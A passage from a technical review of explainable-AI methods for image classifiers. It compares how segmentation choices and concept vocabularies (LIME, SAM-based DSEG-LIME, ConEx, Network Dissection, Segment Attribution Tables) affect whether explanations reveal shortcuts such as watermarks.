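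The text boxes lead partly because no segment covers the area outside them, which is mostly blank paper. Adding one segment for that area cuts insertion from 0.764 to 0.179 and raises deletion from 0.031 to 0.359. These scores are worse than a random order should produce, even though this version has the highest R² in the study. How a method treats this area can therefore matter as much as how well it outlines the text.

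Consistency also depends heavily on the number of segments. The most consistent division is the plain grid, which ignores the text and has only 16 segments. Consistency drops with each finer grid around the text boxes, and at 10 × 10 or finer it is lower than SLIC's. With more segments, LIME has to estimate more coefficients from the same number of altered copies, so chance affects each one more. High consistency is therefore weak evidence that the segments suit the document. If someone cut every page into a top and a bottom half, LIME would probably rank the halves the same way nearly every time, but the reader would learn very little.

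### A shortcut that superpixels can hide

Many pages in RVL-CDIP carry an identification code specific to their category, a real counterpart to the watermark. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers relied on these codes for 25% to 50% of their predictions and became substantially less accurate when the codes were covered. They therefore checked 60 pages by hand to see whether LIME would reveal the codes.

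With text boxes, the code ranked first on 15 of the 60 pages. With SLIC segments, it ranked in the top five on only 5 of those 15. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71. Someone who looked at only the top few SLIC segments on those 10 pages would have had no reason to suspect the code.

The researchers acknowledge that sixty pages is a small sample. They also started with the pages on which text boxes had ranked the code first, so the comparison leaves out any page on which SLIC found a code that the text boxes ranked lower. A high rank also does not prove that the classifier relied on the code. Covering the code on each of the 15 pages and running the classifier again would have tested this directly.

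Telnoff and colleagues think SLIC dilutes the small code's contribution by merging it with the surrounding background. The watermark example suggests otherwise, because merging with something neutral leaves the score at 0.7 and only assigns it to the wrong name. A rank of 39 is easier to explain if SLIC cut the code into pieces or if the linear model was inaccurate, as SLIC's R² of 0.218 suggests. In one of the paper's illustrations, SLIC does spread the code over several segments, although these still receive noticeable attributions.

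### Segmentation compared with other design choices

The comparison of EAC with LIME changed the segments and the scoring together, so their separate effects were unclear. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) varied such choices separately in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method* (XAI means explainable AI). They tested more than 300 combinations of segments, sampling schemes and scoring formulas on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three classifiers, which took close to a billion classifier runs.

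The researchers divided the images in two ways, with a 7 × 7 grid and with SLIC set to 49 segments. Both gave about the same number of segments, so any difference between them came mainly from the segments' shape. The researchers also varied how they assigned scores to pixels. In the ordinary version, every pixel has the score of its segment. In the smoothed version, the fill fades out towards the edge of a hidden segment. Each pixel gets an average of the nearby segments' scores, weighted by how strongly hiding each segment altered that pixel.

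The quality score is roughly the insertion score minus the deletion score, in percentage points. The steps are the same size however the picture is divided. The table shows averages for three of the five formulas.

| Segments and pixel scores | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per segment | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| SLIC, one score per segment | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Grid, smoothed | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
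| SLIC, smoothed | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

With one score per segment, replacing the grid with SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points. Changing the formula within any row changes the result by at most 1.2 points. This supports the title's claim.

The number of random copies per picture had a larger effect than either. LIME's formula scored 6.8 with 50 copies, 24.1 with 400, and 25.8 with several thousand. The low score with 50 is understandable, because 49 segments require 50 values (49 coefficients and a constant), and 50 copies are only just enough to determine them. Dividing a picture more finely therefore requires more copies, or the extra detail will be mostly noise.

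Pihlgren and Främling did not test a trained segmentation model, so their results do not apply directly to SAM. They also warn that nobody knows how well such scores predict whether an explanation is useful to people.

Earlier work had found that segmentation affects LIME's explanations. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to detect malaria in pictures of single blood cells. For 85 infected cells that it classified correctly, they compared LIME's top segment with the area a person had marked as showing the parasite. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. LIME's default quickshift algorithm averaged 0.52, and 0.89 after the researchers adjusted its settings. Felzenszwalb's algorithm, which joins similar neighbouring pixels,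 averaged 0.86. SLIC averaged 0.96, and Compact-Watershed, which grows regions of similar size from scattered starting points, averaged 0.98.

The jump from 0.52 to 0.89 is the most informative result, because only the settings of one algorithm changed. The exact figures deserve less weight, because Schallner and colleagues tuned every algorithm except the default quickshift to maximise this same coefficient. They also warn that Compact-Watershed might do badly where the relevant features are large and irregular, and recommend that experts in each field evaluate the choice of algorithm.

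Their reference was also a person's view of what mattered. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show how much this can differ from what a classifier uses, even when researchers design the data themselves. They trained a network on artificial pictures in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the answer. It reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. They therefore tested attribution methods on a network whose weights they had set by hand to count pixels of certain colours, so they knew exactly which pixels it used. There is no such certainty about the malaria classifier, so a segment that matches the parasite perfectly may still misrepresent what the classifier uses.

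### Refining the segments during the explanation

Ordinary LIME fixes the division of the image into segments before it starts scoring them. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShapBPT* that the scores therefore cannot correct a poor division. An alternative is to start with a few large regions and subdivide only those that turn out to matter.

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) describes a method that cuts the picture into rectangular quarters, calculates a Shapley value for each, and repeats the process only inside the quarters whose value exceeds a threshold. Because the rectangles do not follow the contents of the picture, locating a small or slanted object can take many rounds.

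Rashid and colleagues use regions that follow colours instead. They start from single pixels and repeatedly merge the two neighbouring regions *i* and *j* for which this quantity is smallest:

$$\text{dist}(i,j)=c^2\cdot A\cdot\sqrt{P}$$

Here *c*² is the sum of the squared ranges of the three colour values within the merged region, *A* is the region's area and *P* its perimeter. Small, compact regions of even colour therefore merge first. The merging continues until one region covers the whole picture, and the mergers form a tree. The method then scores regions from the top of the tree down. At each step it splits the region with the largest total attribution, until it has run the classifier a fixed number of times, such as 100 or 1,000. To save runs, it replaces the ordinary Shapley value with a version that averages only over orders in which each branch of the tree appears as a block.

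The paper reports that this tree isolates objects in fewer runs than rectangles do, and that the 20 participants in a user study preferred its explanations. But a search that follows the largest totals can overlook regions where positive and negative evidence cancel out. If the branch with the watermark also contained something that lowered the score by 0.7, the branch's total would be zero, and the method would probably use its runs on other branches.

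### DSEG-LIME

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) applies the same idea to SAM's segments. SAM often returns overlapping masks, such as one for a whole car and others for its doors and windscreen. LIME needs segments that don't overlap, so someone has to choose between the car and its parts. The paper's method, DSEG-LIME, keeps both in a tree and lets the user decide how far down the tree to go.

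1. Run SAM on the picture and discard every segment smaller than 500 pixels.
2. Arrange the rest in a tree. A segment that lies almost entirely inside another becomes its child, as a door does inside a car.
3. Take the segments at the top level, and assign any pixels outside them to the nearest segment.
4. Run LIME on these segments.
5. For more detail, divide the highest-scoring segments into their children and run LIME again.

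A picture of a cross between a horse and a zebra shows the benefit of a finer division. The classifier, EfficientNetB4, labelled the animal a zebra with a probability of only 0.17. At the first level, DSEG-LIME highlighted the entire animal, which does not explain why the classifier chose "zebra" over a kind of horse. At the second, finer level, it highlighted the zebra-like markings.

Knab and colleagues compared the method with ordinary superpixels on 100 pictures. They adjusted the older algorithms to produce about as many segments as SAM, roughly 21 per picture, so that granularity would not favour either side. Each explanation had up to three segments. The table shows the results with standard LIME scoring.

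| Test | DSEG-LIME, first level | DSEG-LIME, second level | SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes when the explanation is hidden (pictures out of 100) | 72 | 45 | 39 |
| Prediction survives when only the explanation is visible (pictures out of 100) | 77 | 63 | 74 |
| Stepwise deletion (lower is better) | 1.12 | 1.29 | 0.81 |
| Variation between repeated runs (lower is better) | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

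At DSEG-LIME's first level, hiding the explanation changes the prediction much more often than with SLIC. This may be partly because a SAM segment tends to cover the whole object, so hiding it leaves little of the object for the classifier to recognise. DSEG-LIME does worse than SLIC on stepwise deletion, but it does better when modified versions of LIME calculate the scores. The second level does worse than the first on all four tests and worse than SLIC on three of them. The finer explanation that helped with the zebra markings is therefore less reliable, on average, than the coarse one.

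In the paper's user study, 87 people rated from 1 to 5 how well explanations of 20 pictures fitted the predicted classes. DSEG-LIME averaged 4.16, and the best superpixel method averaged 3.25. The ratings are therefore evidence of the explanations' plausibility.

A smaller comparison of EAC and DSEG-LIME, on 50 pictures with a ResNet classifier, shows that a good explanation takes more than good outlines. Both methods use SAM, but hiding the explanation changed the prediction in 38 pictures for EAC and 27 for DSEG-LIME. When only the explanation was visible, the prediction stayed the same in 35 pictures for EAC and 20 for DSEG-LIME. The difference in these two tests must come mostly from how the methods select and score segments, so Pihlgren and Främling's finding that the formula hardly matters does not extend to every pair of methods. EAC's explanations were also smaller, but it took about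 327 seconds per picture, compared with 8 for DSEG-LIME.

The tree doesn't fully solve the problem of granularity, because it contains only the parts that SAM found. A banana has no child segments, so its explanation is the same at both levels. For a hermit crab on sand of a similar colour, SAM returned the entire picture as one segment, whereas SLIC at least provided pieces to score.

The 500-pixel limit is more worrying. A patch of 22 × 22 pixels falls below it, and so might a watermark or an identification code. DSEG-LIME discards segments this small, and their pixels become part of a neighbouring or surrounding segment. This is the merger from the first example, and looking at the second level will not undo it because the small segment is no longer in the tree. A lower limit would keep more such details but leave LIME with more coefficients to estimate.

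The user also has to choose the level of segmentation without knowing which one suits the classifier. A person could reasonably use either whole animals or stripes as units. Running LIME at both levels gives two explanations, and their scores are not directly comparable because each explanation comes from a separate linear model.

### Segments drawn by hand

An expert may know the boundaries in an image better than any algorithm. LIMEcraft (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets a user outline a region or upload a finished mask. An algorithm then divides the areas inside and outside the region into as many segments as the user chooses for each. A dermatologist can thus divide a skin lesion finely and the surrounding skin coarsely. In one of the paper's examples, ordinary LIME had divided the lesion into only two segments and the surrounding skin into much smaller ones.

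Fixed outlines also make explanations more stable. Hryniewska and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to ten pictures of handwritten digits. Under strong noise, LIMEcraft's explanations changed less than LIME's, while with little or no noise the two gave similar results. The difference is largely built into the method, since noise can shift an automatic boundary but not one that a person has already drawn.

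LIMEcraft can also recolour, reshape or move the outlined region. This helps show whether a lesion's colour or its shape was responsible for a high score, which no division into segments can reveal. Changing the colour of one lesion changed the classifier's prediction from an ordinary mole, at 55%, to a benign keratosis, at almost 100%. The twenty people who tried the tool rated it above LIME on every question and particularly valued choosing their own segments, but they disagreed about whether editing the picture made a model's weaknesses easier to find.

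Drawing segments by hand works best when the user already suspects which feature matters. Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge that people will not mark a feature they haven't noticed or don't expect to matter. In the dog photograph, most users would outline the dog and leave the watermark to the automatic division of the background, which might isolate it, split it or merge it with the grass.

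## What the segment vocabulary leaves out

Redrawing a segment helps when the thing that matters is in the explanation but poorly outlined, like the watermark that shared a segment with the grass, but not when the method has no segment or word for it. The segment vocabulary is the set of regions, and any names for them, that a segmentation method can supply to an explanation. SAM supplies regions without names, and it may not supply a region for snow. A method that works from a list of words may lack the word "watermark", even if its segmentation model could outline one well. Some things a classifier might use, such as the number of people in a photograph, have no single region to outline.

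### Why the omission is hard to see

A missing concept is easy to overlook because the Shapley values of the available segments always add up to the whole score being explained. This leaves no remainder to suggest that the classifier used something else.

Suppose a photograph shows three people, each in a separate segment, and two classifiers give it a score of 1 for "trio". The first adds 1/3 to the score for each person it detects. The second gives 1 if all three people are visible and 0 otherwise, so only the second depends on the number being right. For simplicity, LIME's linear model here weights every combination of segments equally.

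| | Classifier that adds | Classifier that needs all three |
|---|---|---|
| Score with one, two and three people visible | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Shapley value of each person | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| LIME's coefficient for each person | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| R² of LIME's linear model | 1 | 0.43 |

The Shapley values are the same for both classifiers, and nothing in them refers to a number. LIME does show the difference, because its linear model fits the second classifier badly and predicts 0.5 for the complete picture instead of 1. A user who checks R² therefore has a reason to distrust the coefficients.

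But a low R² can also occur when every relevant part of the image has a segment. It shows only that the segments' effects don't simply add up, as when a classifier needs both the wheel and the body of a car. The linear model can also fit perfectly and still be misleading. When the watermark shares a segment with the grass, hiding one always hides the other, so the linear model attributes the watermark's effect to the grass.

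### How ConEx builds a vocabulary

Naming the segments makes the vocabulary explicit, so someone can at least inspect it. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a method of this kind. It automatically assembles phrases, such as "yellow beak" for a picture of a hornbill, and produces heat maps for them.

1. GPT-4o, a language model, proposes phrases that should distinguish each class from the others.
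2. GroundedSAM looks for each phrase in pictures of the class. It combines SAM with a detector that finds things from a written description, and it returns no mask if it finds nothing.
3. A filter keeps a phrase only if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15% of the class's pictures and its masks reach a "spatial coverage" of at least 20%.
4. The explained model processes 100 masked regions that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts. The difference between the two sets' average activations is the concept vector.
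5. The vector yields a map of where a picture's activations match the concept. ConEx multiplies this map by an ordinary attribution map, which comes from a technique that traces the class score backwards through the network.

For ImageNet, 3,602 concepts passed the filter, or about 3.6 per class if no two classes share one.

GPT-4o described golden retrievers with the phrases "floppy ears", "thick tail", "golden or cream coat", "black nose", "friendly expression", "wavy fur" and "athletic build". Most of these describe a part or a surface. A friendly expression is harder to locate, but the filter has no rule against abstract phrases. It can reject "friendly expression" only if GroundedSAM finds too few masks for it or masks of the wrong size or position. If GroundedSAM outlined dogs' faces, the phrase could pass, and the fourth step would turn 100 dog faces into a vector labelled "friendly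 expression", whether or not the dogs looked friendly. Separating the expression from the face would require a comparison set of unfriendly dogs, but ConEx takes its comparison regions from other concepts in randomly selected classes.

### How the filter treats the background

Elisha and colleagues measure spatial coverage against a mask of the whole object, which GroundedSAM generates from the class name. They use intersection over union (IoU), which is the shared area divided by the total area covered. The Jaccard coefficient in the malaria study is the same measure.

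The paper's formula combines the masks of all the phrases before comparing them with the object, but the filter is supposed to discard phrases one by one. If each phrase has to reach 20% on its own, a phrase for part of the object must cover at least a fifth of the object. The filter would then discard the phrase for a retriever's nose, even if the classifier relied heavily on the nose.

Either way, the filter works against background cues. Snow around a husky shares no area with the husky, so the snow alone has an IoU of zero. For combined masks, suppose the husky fills 30% of the picture and the masks for its parts cover two-thirds of it, or 20% of the picture. The IoU is 20/30, or 0.67. Adding a mask for snow that fills another 60% of the picture leaves the shared area at 20% but increases the combined area to 90%, so the IoU falls to 0.22.

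ConEx would have no concept called "snow" to explain the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to recognise wolves by snow. The heat map might still highlight the snow, because the vector for a concept such as "white fur" could match activations there, but the concept's name would be wrong.

The occurrence threshold also excludes rare cues. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) cites an earlier finding that about 20% of the training pictures of horses in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, had a watermark. That is enough to pass ConEx's occurrence threshold if GPT-4o suggested watermarks as a concept for horses and GroundedSAM detected at least three-quarters of them. A watermark in the corner would still fail on coverage.

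Elisha and colleagues say that ConEx's scores confirm that its explanations are "effective at excluding spurious correlations", and they count this as a strength. But if the classifier relies on a spurious correlation, an explanation that excludes it is unfaithful. They also recommend ConEx for finding such correlations and harmful biases in data, which the filter makes harder. The later steps don't require the filter, so a user who suspected that the classifier relied on snow could add the word by hand, skip the coverage test and build a vector from masks of snow.

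### ConEx's test results

On the usual insertion and deletion tests, ConEx did better than all eight attribution methods in the comparison. These are some of the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.1 | 8.5 |
| IIA, an earlier method from the same group | 58.0 | 9.5 |
| RISE | 54.0 | 13.3 |
| SHAP | 47.0 | 15.5 |

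The lead over IIA is about one point on each test. It recurs, with some variation, on two other networks and on collections of bird and dog photographs, so it is unlikely to be chance. But changing the vocabulary has a larger effect. When Elisha and colleagues raised both of the filter's thresholds to 40%, only 1,022 concepts remained and insertion fell to 57.4. When they lowered the thresholds to 5% and 10%, they had 5,835 concepts and insertion fell to 56.8. They attribute the first drop to the loss of useful concepts and the second to noisy concepts. The explained model and the procedure after the filter were the same in both cases.

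Another experiment suggests where much of the improvement comes from. Elisha and colleagues replaced the attribution map in the fifth step with maps from other methods. Multiplying these maps by ConEx's concept maps raised the insertion score of SHAP from 47.5 to 57.0 and that of Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, from 54.9 to 58.7. So the concept maps improve the ranking of regions even when the underlying attributions are poor, perhaps partly because they concentrate the explanation on whole objects. The same effect could also have raised EAC's insertion score.

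ConEx also came first on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds made of five parts that an experimenter can remove without leaving a grey patch. It scored 0.64 for correctness, against 0.61 for the next best method. Correctness measures whether the parts with high attributions are the ones whose removal lowers the class score. FunnyBirds provides better evidence than insertion and deletion because the altered pictures look normal. But Elisha and colleagues gave ConEx the names of all five parts for this test, so the result is weak evidence of how well it performs when it has to find the right words itself.

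The paper's tests of individual concepts have a similar restriction. They hide or reveal one concept at a time, using masks drawn by SAM. A cue that SAM doesn't outline can't be hidden or revealed separately, so no method benefits from finding it. With a ResNet-50, ConEx scored 51.2 on the insertion version, ahead of 48.2 for MCD, which finds concepts without segments, and 44.9 for ACE. ConEx may also have an advantage over methods whose concepts have other shapes, because its own concepts come from SAM's masks.

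In the human study, 58 people saw a picture with one concept highlighted and had to match it to one of five candidates. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD. In a separate task, participants rated ConEx's sets of concepts for ten classes 8.3 out of 10 for clarity and 8.5 for how well they corresponded to the class. The correspondence rating measures plausibility, so it could be lower for an explanation that revealed a shortcut. "Snow" corresponds poorly to "wolf", so an accurate list of what the biased wolf classifier uses would probably get a lower rating than a list of ears, fur and muzzle.

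Elisha and colleagues list ConEx's dependence on GroundedSAM as a limitation. GroundedSAM can place masks imprecisely, although they consider it reliable enough for large-scale use. They also warn that social biases in the language model could carry over into the explanations. Both warnings concern errors in what these models supply, so they don't cover a cue that GPT-4o never mentions or that the filter removes.

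### Network Dissection

ConEx builds a vector for each word it is given, whereas an older approach starts with the individual units of a hidden layer and looks for a word that fits each one. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied this older approach to convolutional networks, in which each unit produces a grid of activations that shows where in the picture it responds. To name the units, they assembled Broden, a collection of pictures in which people had already marked objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes. An algorithm added colour names, and the full vocabulary has 1,197 concepts.

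For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures. It enlarges the unit's activation grid to the size of the picture, marks the area above that level, and compares the marked area with the labelled regions for every concept:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here *M*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is the area where unit *k* is strongly active in picture *x*, and *L*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) is the area labelled with concept *c*. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

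An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If a unit is strongly active on 1,000 pixels, the lamps in the collection cover 3,000, and the two areas share 200, the IoU is 200/3,800, or 0.053. The unit then counts as a lamp detector even though 80% of its strong activity lies outside lamps. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the order in which networks rank. That is enough for comparing networks, but less useful for understanding what one particular unit does.

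Unlike Shapley values, Network Dissection visibly leaves something unexplained, since some units are left without a name. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a critical assessment from 2023, notes that even in ResNet, the network with the most interpretable units, only a small fraction of units exceed 0.04 for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. It adds that a match does not establish that the network uses the unit for that concept, which would require seeing what happens when the unit is removed.

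An unnamed unit may respond to nothing that people would recognise, or it may respond to something that Broden has no label for. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit of the second kind will score badly, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the method, repeats the warning. Their human evaluation gives an idea of how often this happens. They considered only units that people could interpret consistently, and asked raters whether a label described the picture regions where the unit was most active. In the highest convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of those written by people. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the 37% figure to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures could match good interpretations for only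 a minority of these units.

The method may also assign the nearest available word. It labeled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk", while a person had described the unit as responding to horizontal lines. If the person was right, the label is too specific, and a user might wrongly conclude that the network detects pedestrian crossings.

A unit can go unlabelled even when the vocabulary contains the right word. Broden's scene labels cover the entire picture, and the method labels a unit only if its activity fills enough of the labelled region. Suppose a unit responds in every picture of a kitchen and in no others, but always in an area that covers 3% of the picture. It identifies kitchens perfectly, but its IoU with "kitchen" is 0.03, so it gets no label.

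Matching units to segments can also miss a concept that no single unit represents. Bau and colleagues showed this by replacing the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. The next layer can reverse this change exactly, so the network can still make the same predictions from the same information, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. They took the drop as evidence that training tends to align concepts with individual units. It also means that a lack of matches does not prove the layer lacks the information.

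### Replacing the hand-drawn labels

Hand-drawn labels restrict Network Dissection to pictures that someone has annotated. The later version, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), uses a segmentation network to label the pictures instead. It examines a VGG-16 classifier that assigns photographs to 365 kinds of scene. The segmentation network, Unified Perceptual Parsing, can mark 335 kinds of object, 1,452 object parts and 25 materials, and a separate procedure assigns 11 colour names.

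This vocabulary has more parts than Broden's but fewer objects, of which Broden had 584. Concepts outside it still cannot be found, and automatic labelling makes the labels for those inside it less accurate. The segmentation network's mean IoU is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These averages can hide good results for common categories such as beds and skies. For a category near the average, however, a low match between a unit and a concept could come from either the unit or the segmentation, and a user cannot determine which from the score alone.

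### The same classifier with different labels

If a vocabulary affects which names an explanation contains, explaining one classifier with two sets of labelled pictures should give different explanations. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this on a scene classifier. They explained it once with ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and once with Pascal (10,103 pictures), which are both parts of Broden.

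Their simplest method fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the labels of the things in each picture. The concepts with the largest coefficients form the explanation. These are three of the ten scenes they report.

| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
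| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

Someone who had only the Pascal explanation might think that the classifier recognises hockey arenas by toys and roads, and couldn't tell from the list that a better explanation was available.

Network Dissection's labels also changed with the collection. Of 123 units that Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled with each collection, 60 received very different names. Some differences were harmless, such as "plant" and "potted plant", but one unit was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. A unit's score for the other collection's concept was usually below the 0.04 threshold, which suggests that most of these units were not detecting both concepts. Concept vectors for the same word also pointed in nearly unrelated directions when they were learned from different collections.

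Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the difference between the pictures. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the classifier's training data. But the two collections also have different labels, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the labels from that of the pictures. Labelling the same pictures with each vocabulary would separate the two effects.

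A second set of experiments raises doubts about explanations that use sensible-looking concepts. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes that the classifier detects toilets and uses them to recognise bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that toilets should then be easier to learn than bathrooms. They trained a linear model to detect each concept from the features of an ImageNet network, and compared its precision with the scene classifier's precision for each class, after adjusting for how common each concept and class was. Overall, Broden's concepts were much harder to learn than the scene classes. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom".

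The comparison is not quite even, because the class scores come from a network trained on scenes, while the concept scores come from a linear model added to a network trained on ImageNet. This difference may explain some of the gap. An unreliable toilet detector could also contribute a little to recognising a bathroom. But the result makes it more plausible that the classifier uses something easier to detect, such as tiled walls, that often appears with toilets and bathtubs. A linear model can give weight only to the concepts on its list. If "tiles" is not among them, the weight goes to whatever usually appears in the same pictures. A prediction of "bedroom" in the same paper may be an example, since "sky" had the third-largest coefficient and counted in favour. The sky is hardly evidence of a bedroom, though it could stand in for a window or a certain kind of light.

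*Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) argues that any fixed list of concepts may bias an explanation and miss important parts of the computation. Making the list longer helps only up to a point, because people have to read the explanation. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in a picture when the explanation had 8 concepts, and 57% when it had 32. Most participants preferred explanations with at most 32 concepts. A method can search thousands of concepts and display only the strongest few, but the display then omits the rest of the evidence.

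### Segment Attribution Tables

A named vocabulary can include the background. Hinns and Martens use one in their Segment Attribution Tables, which are meant to detect shortcuts. They first compute a heat map that gives each pixel an attribution for the explained model's prediction. A segmentation model then finds regions that match a list of words. For each region, the table records the absolute value of its pixels' average attribution. Averaging these entries over many pictures shows, for example, that an ImageNet classifier relies most on the eyes when it recognises chihuahuas.

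To test the method on background cues, Hinns and Martens trained a classifier on photographs in which each action nearly always took place in the same setting, such as climbing on rock walls and diving underwater. They trained a second on a more varied mixture. For climbing, diving and fishing, the person had a higher attribution in the second classifier than in the first, while rock, water and sea generally had lower ones. The person had the highest attribution in only one of the six cases, so even the second classifier depended heavily on the setting. ConEx's filter would have tended to remove the words that revealed this dependence.

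In another experiment, they put watermarks in the corners of some training pictures of zebras but none of the pictures of horses. They then trained a series of classifiers with different proportions of watermarked zebras. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebras had one. Accuracy remained fairly stable up to 25%, when accuracy on test pictures with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would probably have missed the shortcut then. The watermark appeared in different corners, but this didn't matter because the tables group regions by name.

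The researchers knew about the watermark and had replaced "neck" with "watermark" on their list of twelve words. For real classes, they asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic regions and edited its answers so that the regions would be detectable and "not too abstract". The method can therefore show that a model relies on a background or an artefact if someone includes the word for it, but it selects against abstract concepts from the start. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that choosing the words requires expert oversight, and that wrong labels, undetected objects and unsuitable granularity all make the tables less useful.

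Segmentation also affects the ranking. In one version of the table, a region that the segmentation model doesn't find in a picture is ranked last for that picture, so easily found regions tend to rank higher. Hinns and Martens caution that the close agreement among six heat-map methods on chihuahuas could be misleading, because all six used the same segments. Averaging attribution per pixel also favours small regions. If a watermark and a lawn ten times its size have the same total attribution, the watermark's average is ten times as high. The table records totals too, so users can check for this.

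Making the heat map before the segments has one advantage over scoring segments directly, because a user can add up the attribution that falls outside every named region. If that share is large, the list of words is probably missing something, and the heat map shows where to look. Hinns and Martens don't report this figure, but it would take little extra work to compute. It would reveal an unnamed watermark or patch of snow, but not that a classifier had counted the people in a photograph, because the attribution would fall on the people, who are already named.

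## Why abstract concepts are harder to tie to a region

The word "person" in an explanation's vocabulary can label everyone in a photograph, but it doesn't indicate how many people there are. Adding the word "three" would not solve this, because the number has no location in the picture for a segmentation model to find. "Danger" and "freedom" raise a similar difficulty. People commonly call all of these concepts abstract, but they are hard to outline for different reasons, and some concepts that people consider concrete are hard to outline too.

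### Concreteness, visibility and outlines

Psychologists measure how abstract a word is by asking people to rate it. Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman (2014), in *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, collected ratings for 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions from over 4,000 people, with about 25 raters per item. A rating of 5 meant that a person could experience the word's meaning directly, through the senses or actions, and explain it by pointing or demonstrating, as with "couch" or "jump". A rating of 1 meant that the meaning depended on other words, as with "justice". A word's concreteness is its average rating, which is 4.17 for "sailing" and 1.41 for "equality".

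The ratings agree closely with older ones, but they reflect some senses more than others. Although the instructions mentioned all five senses, concreteness rises with how strongly people see or touch a thing (correlations of 0.45 and 0.41) and falls slightly with how strongly they hear it (−0.26). "Deafening" therefore scores 1.41, the same as "equality". Brysbaert and colleagues also report the objection that abstract words may form separate groups, such as words for emotions, mental states and mathematics, instead of lying at one end of a single scale. This matters for images because a number and a mood are hard to outline for different reasons.

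A concept is visible if someone can tell whether it applies by looking at the picture, which is different from being concrete. "Atom" scores 3.34 for concreteness, slightly above "on" at 3.25, although a photograph can show that a cup is on a table but can't show an atom.

Concreteness doesn't guarantee a boundary either, meaning an outline that different people would draw in roughly the same place and that contains the concept and little else. "Dozen" scores 4.66 for concreteness. In the copy of the list in Hugging Face's *English Words Concreteness Rating*, "indigo" and "beardless" both score 4.36. Indigo has no outline except that of the thing it colors, and "beardless" describes the absence of a beard.

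Six examples show how visibility and boundaries come apart.

| Concept | Visible? | Where an outline could go |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes on a zebra | Yes | Around the zebra, which also has a shape and a size |
| Three apples | Yes | Around each apple or around all of them |
| A cup left of a plate | Yes | Around the cup and the plate, wherever they stand |
| An empty glass | Usually | Around the glass, which would be the same if it were full |
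| A crate usable as a seat | Partly, since its strength may not show | Around the crate |
| Freedom | Only through context or convention | Around a symbol such as a broken chain, if there is one |

Someone could remove most of these concepts without removing any object, by making changes that hiding a segment does not make. Painting the zebra brown would remove its stripes, adding a fourth apple would mean there were no longer three, and mirroring the picture would put the cup on the right. Pouring water into the glass would mean it was no longer empty. Sawing through the crate's supports would make it unsafe to sit on, perhaps with no visible change.

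*Seeing the Intangible* (Martinez Pandiani and Presutti, 2023), a survey of research on classifying images by such concepts, uses "abstract" more narrowly, only for concepts such as violence, freedom and danger, which "do not possess a single and perceptually bounded object as referent" and whose content varies more from person to person. The survey places these among interpretations, together with symbols and cultural values. It puts actions, events, relations and the purposes of objects in a separate "commonsense" group, because viewers mostly agree about them. Emotions and aesthetic qualities are two more groups.

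A concept is easier to use in an experiment when viewers agree on it. A researcher can check whether a classifier counted the apples correctly, but two viewers may reasonably disagree about whether a picture expresses freedom. Numbers and relations are therefore better for testing whether the lack of an outline causes problems, because disputed labels can't explain the result.

### Two questions about a prediction of danger

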